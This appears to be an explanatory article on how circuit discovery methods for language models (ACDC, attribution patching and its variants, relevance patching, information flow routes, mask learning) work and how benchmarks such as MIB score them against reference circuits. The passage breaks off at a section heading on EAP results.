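# Multi-task benchmarks for circuit discovery methods in language models

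## What a circuit is and why methods for finding one need a shared test

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. In language models, much of this work is a search for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers hypothesise performs a particular task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers found the first circuits by hand, through long series of experiments on one task in one model. A circuit discovery method automates the search by taking a model and a task and returning a circuit.

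There are now many such methods. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library with thirteen of them. They do not all return the same result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, on one much-studied task, different set-ups pick out different incomplete groups of components, and none recovers the whole circuit that researchers had earlier found by hand.

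A multi-task benchmark, or suite, compares circuit discovery methods on equal terms. Its makers fix the tasks, models and prompts in advance, run every method on them and score all the resulting circuits by the same rules. Comparisons across several tasks began in 2023. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes a public leaderboard for these methods.

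### The model as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position. Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back into it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

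Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a head in layer 9 contains a separate contribution from every head and MLP block in earlier layers. Researchers can therefore ask what would happen if just one of those contributions changed. They represent the model as a computation graph, in which the nodes are the components and an edge connects one node's output to the input of a later node, even one many layers away. A circuit is a part of this graph.

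The graph is large even for a small model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Any subset of those edges is a candidate circuit, so there are too many to try them all.

Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. A node may be a whole attention head, a single neuron, or one head at one token position. Edges provide information that a list of nodes lacks. If head A influences the output only through head B, the circuit has an edge from A to B and another from B to the output. If A also contributes to the output directly, the circuit has the same nodes but a third edge, from A to the output.

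### A task is a set of prompts

One of the prompts in MIB is "After Nick and John spent some time at the car dealership ...", and the correct next word is "John". Nick is the subject of the second clause and John is the indirect object, the person who receives something, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and traced a circuit for it in GPT-2 Small. The paper points out that three steps are enough to solve it: list the names so far (Nick, John, Nick), remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

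In practice, a collection of sentences represents the task. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and used each with the first two names in either order. They filled the templates from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) observe in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that researchers in this field do not formally specify tasks, which are human concepts, but represent them with datasets of inputs and outputs. "The IOI circuit" is thus shorthand for a circuit found with a particular collection of sentences.

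Most discovery methods also need a second collection of prompts that lack some feature of the task. MIB's circuit track pairs the prompt above with a counterfactual prompt, which has the same first clause but continues "Bob offered a nail to". No name occurs twice in the counterfactual prompt, so neither Nick nor John is the right answer. Everything else is unchanged, including the use of English, the mention of a dealership and the need for a name at the end. Each name is a single token, so the two prompts stay aligned position by position.

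### Patching one component

Activation patching uses such a pair of prompts to test whether a component matters. An activation is the value a component produces on a given input. In an invented example, the model gives "John" a logit of 16 and "Nick" a logit of 12 on the original prompt. The logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus that of the chosen wrong answer, is 4. On the counterfactual prompt, both names get a logit of 14, so the difference is 0.

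The researcher then runs the original prompt again, but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the Bob prompt and lets the later layers recompute. Suppose "John" now comes out at 14.5 and "Nick" at 13.5. The difference has fallen from 4 to 1, so changing this one head has removed three quarters of the model's preference for John, and the head's output must depend on the repeated name. With another head, the difference might fall only from 4 to 3.9. That head may have no part in the task, it may do something that both prompts require, such as signalling that a name comes next, or another part of the model may compensate for the change.

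Patching an edge is a finer version of the same experiment. Only one later component receives the replaced signal, and the others still receive the original.

The replacement can also go the other way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes noising, which puts counterfactual signals into the original run to see what breaks the behaviour, from denoising, which puts original signals into the counterfactual run to see what restores it. The two can give different results. If either of two heads is enough for the task, noising one has no effect, but denoising one restores the behaviour. The results are reversed if the task needs both heads, because noising one is then enough to disrupt the behaviour and denoising one is not enough to restore it.

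Real models do contain heads that can each do the same job. Wang and colleagues switched off all three heads that normally copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 Small, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing this work took it over. A method that tests components one at a time can easily underrate those that have backups.

The logit difference cancels whatever raises both names equally, which leaves the choice between John and Nick. Logits also add up in a way that probabilities do not. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work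 against the right answer. However, the difference rises when the wrong answer's logit falls as well as when the right answer's logit rises. If the model starts out favouring the wrong name, a patch that merely damages the model can look like an improvement.

### Ablating everything else

To test a whole circuit, researchers leave it unchanged and replace all the signals outside it at once. Replacing a signal this way is called ablation, and researchers have to choose the replacement value.

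Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant, and zero is an arbitrary substitute. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. An average over many sentences no longer distinguishes John from Fred, but it keeps whatever the sentences have in common. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the repetition that the model relies on. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

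Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from the paired prompt, here the one with Bob. The usual argument for it is that the component produces this value on some input, which may not be true of a zero or an average. MIB scores all its circuits this way. In the discovery step, Mueller and colleagues also tried learned values, trained to reduce the model's task performance as little as possible. Seth and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, warn that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

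With patching and mean ablation, Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Applied to the Nick and John prompt, their account runs as follows. One group of heads registers that the second "Nick" is a repeat. A second group passes this on and turns the attention of later heads away from Nick. The name movers, the heads that they had switched off in the backup experiment, then copy the remaining name to the output. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and with every head outside the circuit ablated it was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. (They left the MLP blocks in place throughout.)

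### Judging a circuit without the answer

Even this circuit, probably the most closely studied in the field, is not known to be the right one. Wang and colleagues found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, with a gap as large as 3.09. The model must therefore use something that the circuit lacks. Matching the model's output is evidently not enough to show that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit they tried, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right name, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, yet its incompleteness was easier to show.

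Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, because nobody designed one. Researchers can test an image classifier by comparing its answers with labels, but they have no labels showing which edges belong to a circuit. Mueller and colleagues remark that if they knew the circuit, they could count how many of its edges a method finds and how many wrong ones it adds.

Researchers can evaluate a method's circuit in two ways. They can compare it with a reference circuit that people either found by hand or built into a special model. They can also measure its faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour on the task remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Conmy and colleagues used both measures and called both imperfect.

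A method can be scored against a circuit found by hand, but that circuit may have gaps, as the IOI circuit does, and the method would then lose marks for correctly finding a missing head. If the circuit was built into the model, the correct answer is known, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* relays the concern that results on artificial models may not carry over to ordinary trained ones. Faithfulness can be measured without a reference circuit, but the score depends on the ablation used, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases in which the worse of two circuits scores higher.

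With measures this uncertain, a win on a single task is weak evidence. Mueller and colleagues noted in 2025 that papers on methods and metrics tended to use "only one or two tasks and only one or two models". They accept that this can work as a proof of concept, but it doesn't show whether a method works elsewhere, because tasks differ in what the model has to do. In IOI the model selects an answer that is already in the prompt, while in an addition task it has to produce a number that isn't. A method that handles backup heads poorly may do well on a task where there are none.

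The best method also depends on the model. In MIB, patching every edge to measure its effect exactly gave the circuits that best matched GPT-2 Small on IOI. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, a newer model, it fell far behind faster methods that only estimate each edge's effect. Mueller and colleagues suspect this is partly because they ran the slow exact method on fewer examples. Even so, testing only GPT-2 Small would have led to a different choice of best method than testing only Qwen-2.5.

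A suite with several tasks and models at least partly addresses this problem, but it does less to address how results depend on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results are evidence only about the model's behaviour on the prompts used. In the IOI study, for example, Wang and colleagues added a short sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, similar to placing "John had a good day" between the two halves of the Nick and John prompt. A reader would still call this the same task, but GPT-2 Small now preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, and some of the circuit's heads attended to the extra mention, a pattern that the original sentences could not have revealed.

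Rai and colleagues object more generally that the usual procedure averages over all the prompts in a dataset and returns one circuit, which assumes without testing that the model processes every prompt in the same way. If that assumption fails, the choice of prompts may limit what a high score on a suite means. The score could show only that a method finds the parts of the model that handle a few dozen sentence frames when one name changes, rather than how the model identifies indirect objects in general.

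## How the competing methods choose edges

Most circuit discovery methods start from a graph, prompt pairs and a metric such as the logit difference, but they differ in how they determine which edges matter. Patching an edge gives the most direct evidence, but it takes a separate run of the model for each edge. Much of the work since 2023 has therefore aimed at similar results with less computation.

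Each edge runs from a sender to a receiver. When the receiver is an attention head, researchers usually treat it as having three inputs. The query and key inputs together determine which token positions the head attends to, and the value input determines what it copies from them. One sender can therefore have three edges to the same head.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. ACDC starts from the full graph and tries removing each edge in turn by counterfactual ablation. It leaves the edge out if the output barely changes and puts it back otherwise.

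The search runs from the output back towards the input. At each node it goes through the incoming edges, by default from the latest senders to the earliest. To measure the damage, ACDC compares the full model's next-token probabilities with those of the reduced graph, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. ACDC removes an edge for good if

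KL(full model ‖ graph without the edge) − KL(full model ‖ current graph) < τ

where both divergences are averages over the prompts and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Suppose the current graph has a divergence of 0.20, τ is 0.05, and removing the next edge raises the divergence to 0.23. The edge goes, and the next test starts from 0.23. Since each test considers only the increase, many small losses can add up to a large one.

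The threshold controls the circuit's size only indirectly. On a task where a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, a threshold of 0.005 left 258 of the model's 1,377 edges, and a threshold of 0.095 left 34. To get circuits of several sizes, a researcher has to repeat the search with different thresholds.

Conmy and colleagues also tried the logit difference in place of the KL divergence. A reduced graph can score the right answer further above the wrong one than the full model does, so a search that maximises the logit difference can select a graph that behaves differently from the full model. In one early run on IOI, the reduced graph's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the circuit found by hand had 3.55. The KL divergence penalises a departure in either direction and needs no list of right and wrong answers. Even with the KL divergence, ACDC found the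 IOI heads that lower the right name's logit only at very small thresholds, where it also kept many heads that the original study had not described.

The order in which ACDC tests edges also affects which ones it keeps. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which two heads, with outputs x and y, feed an MLP that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When x and y are both 1, the result is 1, and it stays at 1 if either of them drops to 0. If ACDC tests x first, the result doesn't change, so it removes x. Removing y as well would lower the result to 0, so it keeps y. The circuit therefore includes only one of two heads that can each produce the result, and the order alone determines which. In a real model, on a task of continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, Conmy and colleagues got better results by testing each layer's heads in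 ascending rather than descending order of their index, although the index is only a label.

ACDC's running time grows with the number of edges, because it tests each edge with another forward pass over all the prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, with 50 prompts and heads not split into query, key and value inputs, one search took eight minutes on an A100 GPU. With the heads split, searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 Small. If each test took one second, a single search of that model would take about 45 days.

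Exact edge activation patching uses the same intervention as ACDC, but it tests each edge separately against the intact model, so the order doesn't matter. An edge's score is the change in the metric, averaged over the prompts. Because every edge gets a score, one round of tests yields circuits of any size. However, the method needs about as many forward passes as ACDC, and Mueller and colleagues could run it on only the two smallest of the four language models in MIB within their one-week limit. It also does worse than ACDC on the toy model, because removing either head alone changes nothing and both get a score of 0.

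### Estimating all the edges from one gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these thousands of experiments with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used the gradient of the metric, which indicates how fast the metric would change if a given activation moved slightly. If the metric changed at that same rate all the way, multiplying the rate by the size of the move would give the full effect of patching. For an edge from sender u to receiver v, the score is

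score(u → v) = (a − a′) · g

Here a is the sender's output on the original prompt, a′ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and g is the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input on the original prompt. All three are vectors, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Papers differ in the sign they use, but with the sign used here, a positive score means the edge supports the right answer.

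EAP is fast because a receiver's input is a sum of contributions, one from each incoming edge. A small change in any one contribution affects the metric exactly as the same change in the total would, so a single gradient serves all the edges into that receiver. One backward pass, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, produces these gradients for every receiver. For each prompt pair, EAP therefore needs two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. Syed and colleagues then average each edge's absolute score over the prompt pairs and keep the highest-scoring edges.

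EAP estimates the effects of patching rather poorly. On the Python documentation task, which uses a model small enough for every edge to be patched, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects, and on the line of best fit they were about twice the true effects. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved some of the worst-estimated edges from their original to their counterfactual signal, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. EAP still competed with ACDC at recovering circuits found by hand. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone.

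EAP also fails when the metric is KL divergence. On the original prompt, the unpatched model's output has zero divergence from itself, which is the minimum. The gradient there is therefore zero, and every edge gets a score of 0.

### When the gradient is flat

Edge attribution patching (EAP) can estimate an effect of 0 for a component that does affect the metric. Suppose the component's activation is one number, a, and the metric is min(a, 1), which rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is 1. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so EAP's estimate is (3 − 0) × 0 = 0.

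Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, a technique that researchers already used to work out which parts of an input matter. It averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and the original. With five steps, the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Ten steps give 0.9, a hundred give 0.99, and finer steps approach the true value of 1. (The formula printed in the MIB paper also includes the starting point, 0, but still divides by five, which would give 1.2.)

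In a real model, researchers have to decide what to move along this path. The version by Hanna and colleagues, which MIB calls EAP-IG-inputs, blends the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input. In the Nick and John example, the second of five steps makes the vector for the second "Nick" 40% "Nick" and 60% "Bob", and the model computes everything else from this blend. The score is

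score(u → v) = (a − a′) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

where g₁ to gₘ are the gradients at the m blends. The last blend is the original prompt itself, so with m = 1 the method is just EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which makes it about five times slower than EAP, and found that three steps gave almost equally faithful circuits. This method also works with the KL divergence, because the model's output on a blend differs from its output on the original prompt and the gradient there is no longer zero.

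EAP-IG-activations, which Hanna and colleagues credit to Marks and colleagues (2024), blends the components' outputs instead of the embeddings. This is closer to the min(a, 1) example, where the activation itself moved. But blending the outputs of one layer changes what later layers receive, so the method must handle each layer separately. The number of passes is therefore the number of steps times the number of layers. For five steps in a 12-layer model, that is about 60 passes, compared with 5 when blending the embeddings.

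More accurate estimates of patching effects apparently do not explain why EAP-IG finds better circuits, although the flat-gradient example suggests they would. Measured against exact patching, EAP-IG-inputs had only slightly smaller errors than EAP and tended to rank edges less accurately, yet its circuits were more faithful on many tasks. Blending the embeddings changes every component at once, so even with unlimited steps the score need not approach the effect of patching one edge. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging the gradients at just the two ends of the path. In the flat-gradient example this gives 1.5 instead of the correct 1, but on five of their six tasks the circuits were about as good as those from EAP-IG.

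Other researchers have tried to reduce the error directly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of a gradient estimate as

error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Some earlier fixes used only the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it, and that correcting with the local value was worse than not correcting at all. Their own correction adds the ½ δᵀHδ term, at about three times the cost of a backward pass. It wouldn't help in the flat example, since at 3 the second derivative is also 0. They therefore have a version that splits the path into steps, as integrated gradients does. With five steps it cut the error by up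 to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Their analysis is of patching whole components rather than edges, and the experience with EAP-IG is a reason to doubt that smaller errors always bring better circuits.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (RelP) takes only one backward pass, like EAP, but replaces the gradient g in the EAP formula with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique for explaining a network's predictions. It passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer according to fixed rules.

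In a transformer, most of RelP's rules treat part of a calculation as a constant. For example, the common activation function GELU multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. An ordinary gradient includes the effect of x on this factor, while RelP holds the factor fixed. RelP also holds fixed the scaling in normalisation layers and the attention weights, which determine how much a head takes from each position. Where two signals multiply each other, as in the gated MLP blocks of many newer models, RelP assigns half the credit to each.

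The same treatment gives the right answer in the flat example. At a = 3, min(a, 1) equals a × 1/3. Holding the factor of 1/3 fixed gives ρ = 1/3 and an estimate of (3 − 0) × 1/3 = 1. The estimate is correct because the counterfactual activation is 0. If that activation were 2, the metric would be 1 on both prompts, so the true effect would be 0. EAP would correctly give 0, but this method would give (3 − 2) × 1/3 = 1/3.

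Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and the node version of EAP with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. RelP's advantage was largest for MLP blocks and the residual stream. For the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for EAP's.

The method treats attention weights as constants, which is a drawback for finding circuits because no credit passes back through a head's query and key inputs. It would therefore give a score of 0 to the edges through which some IOI heads turn later heads' attention away from the repeated name.

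RelP and EAP-IG can select very different components of a model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran both methods on six tasks in five models and kept the highest-scoring tenth of the heads and MLP blocks for each prompt. For the same task, the overlap between the two methods' circuits (the number of components in both, divided by the number in either) was 0.23 on average. The overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks was 0.56, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

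### Scoring edges without a counterfactual

Information flow routes, a method by Ferrando and Voita (2024), involves no patching and no gradients. It compares a sender's output with the receiver's total input, on the assumption that a contribution that closely resembles the total has supplied much of it. In the version that Mueller and colleagues adapted for MIB, an edge's raw score is

max(‖b‖ − ‖a − b‖, 0)

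where a is the sender's output, b is the receiver's total input, and ‖ ‖ is the sum of a vector's absolute entries. Dividing by the total of the raw scores into that receiver makes them add up to 1.

Suppose that a receiver's input is (4, 2), the sum of (3, 2) from one sender and (1, 0) from another. The input has size 6. The vector (3, 2) differs from the input by 1, so its sender gets a raw score of 6 − 1 = 5. The vector (1, 0) differs by 5, so its sender gets 6 − 5 = 1. The final scores are 5/6 and 1/6.

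This method needs only the activations from an ordinary forward pass. But its formula includes neither the right answer nor the counterfactual, so the scores don't separate what the model needs to choose "John" over "Nick" from what it needs for any English sentence. A large signal that is the same in both prompts can score higher than a small signal that determines the choice. Each score also measures only an edge's share of the input to one receiver, so an edge that supplies 90% of the input to an irrelevant head scores higher than one that supplies 10% of the input to a crucial head.

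### Learning a mask

The methods so far either test edges or score them separately. Mask learning instead searches for a whole set of edges that work together. It gives each edge a number z between 0 and 1 and feeds each receiver the sum, over all its senders, of

z · a + (1 − z) · a′

When an edge's mask value z is 1, the edge carries its normal signal. At z = 0 it carries the counterfactual signal, and in between it carries a mixture. Training adjusts the mask while the model's weights stay fixed. The training objective combines a measure of how far the output is from the full model's, usually the KL divergence, with a penalty for keeping many edges. The sender's output a is taken from the current, partly ablated run, so the value of keeping an edge depends on which others are still there.

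A circuit needs each edge to be either in or out, but gradient descent needs numbers that can change gradually. In Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues draw each z at random from a distribution that training can shift. They stretch the distribution to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cut it off at 0 and 1, so that many draws land exactly on one of those values. The size penalty depends on the gap between the share of edges removed so far, s, and a target, t:

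λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The target fraction of removed edges rises during training, while the weights λ₁ and λ₂ adjust. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final target above 1, even though a run can't remove more than all the edges, because runs tend to settle slightly below the target. They had difficulty getting small circuits until they added a mask for each node, which can remove all of the node's outgoing edges together. After training, they round each mask value to 0 or 1, using a cut-off such as 0.5.

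*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposed uniform gradient sampling, which learns a probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit. Each training step switches most edges fully on or off at random according to these probabilities. With probability θ(1 − θ), an edge instead gets a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This happens 25% of the time at θ = 0.5 but only 9% at θ = 0.9, so the partial values go mainly to edges whose membership in the circuit is still uncertain.

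Li and Janson sample uniformly because the average gradient over the samples equals the full effect of switching the edge off, a fact that integrated gradients also relies on. In the flat example, a random point between 0 and 3 lies on the sloping part a third of the time, so the average estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1. Li and Janson avoid training the partial values directly because those tend to settle at whatever strength suits the task best, leaving the edge neither kept nor removed. Since the other edges switch on and off between steps, the method measures each edge's effect alongside many different combinations of the others.

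Mask learning needs a lot of memory. A normal transformer stores only the residual stream, but in mask learning every receiver reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store each output separately. Bhaskar and colleagues spread the training for CodeLlama-13B over several GPUs. Mueller and colleagues couldn't fit uniform gradient sampling for their larger models on an 80 GB GPU, even with one prompt at a time.

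An optimiser may also find a set of parts that imitates the model's output but isn't what the model normally uses. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling a model's weights so that it could no longer do the task. A learned mask over nodes could still bring the shuffled model's output closer to the original's, especially with zero ablation, which they took as a sign that the method is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist. The size penalty also discourages keeping backups, because when either of two heads is enough, dropping one makes the circuit smaller without reducing accuracy. On the toy model with two interchangeable heads, the learned mask kept only one.

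### Turning scores into a circuit

ACDC and Edge Pruning return a circuit directly. The other methods score the edges, and researchers then have to choose which ones to keep. (For uniform gradient sampling, Mueller and colleagues use the learned probabilities as scores.) The simplest way to choose is to keep the n edges with the highest scores, but these may not form a connected circuit.

Take an invented graph with four edges:

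| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| A → B | 0.9 |
| C → output | 0.3 |
| input → C | 0.2 |
| B → output | 0.1 |

The top two edges are A → B and C → output. The edge into B is useless because nothing connects B to the output. C reaches the output, but it has no incoming edge in the circuit, so it receives only counterfactual signals. The circuit therefore passes on no information about the original prompt.

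Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search instead. It starts from the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. In this graph it adds C → output and then input → C, which completes a path. The drawback is that a low-scoring edge can delay a high-scoring one. A → B has the highest score, but it comes last because it can be added only after B → output. Greedy search can also leave nodes without any input, which Hanna and colleagues delete afterwards. They found that greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges, but Mueller and colleagues found that the top n worked well enough for every method except information flow routes, whose scores are comparable only among edges into the same node.

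Researchers also have to choose whether to rank edges by signed or absolute score. The IOI heads that make the correct name less likely have edges with strongly negative scores. Ranking by signed score puts these edges last and yields a circuit that does the task well, sometimes better than the full model. Ranking by absolute score puts them near the top and yields a circuit that behaves more like the full model, including how it suppresses the correct name. Mueller and colleagues use signed scores when MIB measures task performance and absolute scores when it measures similarity to the full model.

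### What separate scores leave out

All the scoring methods except mask learning score each edge as if its importance didn't depend on the other edges. This fails when edges interact. Suppose two edges carry the values x and y, and the metric is x × y. Both values are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Removing either edge lowers the metric by 1, and so does removing both, but the separate scores add up to 2. With interchangeable heads, as in the toy model, the separate scores add up to less than the effect of removing both, so a circuit built from them may omit both heads.

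Zhang and Wang show that patching two components together adds a term to the effect, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, that depends on both changes and is absent from the components' separate scores. Calculating this term for every pair is impractical because the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 Small form more than 500 million pairs.

Exact patching and EAP measure an edge's effect while the rest of the model is intact, but the finished circuit has to run with nearly everything else ablated. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may partly explain why exact patching does not always give the best circuits. ACDC accounts for some interactions between edges because it tests each edge in a graph that has already lost others, but its results depend on the order of testing. Mask learning accounts for interactions most fully, but uniform gradient sampling, a mask-learning method, did not rank first in MIB either.

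These methods all combine the evidence from different prompts before they choose any edges. ACDC averages the divergence, the scoring methods average the scores, and mask learning fits one mask to the whole training set. This produces a single circuit per dataset, which Rai and colleagues object to. An edge that has an effect of 1.0 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the others averages 0.1, so it ranks below an edge that has an effect of 0.2 on every prompt. With signed scores, an edge that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the other half averages 0. Li and Subramani instead find a circuit for each prompt, then keep the components that appear in at least a chosen share of these circuits. This records how often a component recurs, but it still returns a single circuit for the task and would drop a mechanism that the model uses on only a few prompts.

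## Scoring methods against a reference circuit

If researchers already know the circuit for a task, they can test a discovery method by counting how many of the known edges it finds. Conmy and colleagues did this for several tasks in the 2023 paper that introduced ACDC. They treated circuit discovery as a classification problem. Every edge in the model is either inside or outside the reference circuit, and a good method keeps the edges inside it and drops the rest.

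### From edges to a score

Two rates measure how well a method recovers the reference circuit. The true positive rate is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method keeps. The false positive rate is the share of the model's other edges that it keeps. Suppose four of a model's ten edges are in the reference circuit, and a method keeps three of those four and two of the other six. Its true positive rate is 3/4 and its false positive rate is 2/6.

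The true-positive and false-positive rates both rise as the method keeps more edges, so researchers vary the circuit's size and plot one rate against the other as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the reference circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Because ACDC returns a circuit rather than a ranking, Conmy and colleagues ran it at many thresholds and joined the best results with a deliberately pessimistic line.

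A method can have a high area under the ROC curve and still return many wrong edges, because most of a model's edges lie outside the circuit. Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit contains 1,041 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,900 edges. A method that found half of the circuit's edges with a false positive rate of 1% would return about 520 right edges and 320 wrong ones.

### Tasks that researchers had already solved by hand

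Conmy and colleagues chose five tasks because earlier work had provided a complete circuit for each. Three of them were IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 Small has to complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. The metric for this task is the total probability of the valid numbers minus that of the invalid ones. In Docstring, a four-layer model with no MLP blocks has to name the next argument of a function in Python documentation.

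The other two tasks used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", and the other reverses a list. The circuits, which have 10 and 15 edges, follow from the programs, so nobody had to discover them.

Conmy and colleagues added a sixth task, induction, which had no reference circuit. In this task, a two-layer model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, so after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it should output "ley". They plotted each circuit's KL divergence from the full model against its number of edges, and ACDC had a slight advantage over the other methods.

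The prompt sets were small. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 examples of a single sentence template, although the original study had used 15 templates. Their IOI score therefore measures how well a method recovers a circuit from one template.

### How ACDC scored

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods, which they adapted to the problem. Subnetwork Probing learns a mask over nodes. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks nodes by a gradient estimate, much as the node version of attribution patching does. For both older methods, they counted an edge as part of the circuit if the method kept the nodes at both ends. The table gives the AUROC over edges.

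| Task | Search metric | Ablation | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | counterfactual | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | logit difference | counterfactual | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | counterfactual | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | probability difference | counterfactual | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL divergence | counterfactual | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
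| Docstring | logit difference | counterfactual | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Tracr, fraction of "x" | squared error | counterfactual | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, fraction of "x" | squared error | zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | squared error | counterfactual | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | squared error | zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With the KL divergence and counterfactual ablation, ACDC came first on all three language tasks. But its score depended heavily on the settings. On Greater-Than, switching from the KL divergence to the task's own metric took ACDC from first place to below chance. On the list-reversing program, switching to zero ablation raised it from 0.200 to a perfect score. With the KL divergence on IOI, however, zero ablation lowered its score from 0.869 to 0.539.

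The Tracr results are probably related to signals that stay the same between prompts. Counterfactual ablation can't reveal an edge that carries the same value on both prompts, but zero ablation removes that value. Token position information is one such signal. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise it in the counterfactuals because ACDC otherwise missed every component that depended only on position.

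A single circuit can also look much better than the area suggests. In one Greater-Than run, ACDC kept 68 edges, all in the reference circuit, and they covered all five component types that the original study described. Conmy and colleagues reported this result in their abstract. The run found about a quarter of the reference circuit's 262 edges. It used the task's own metric, for which ACDC's area over all thresholds was only 0.461.

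### EAP on the same tasks

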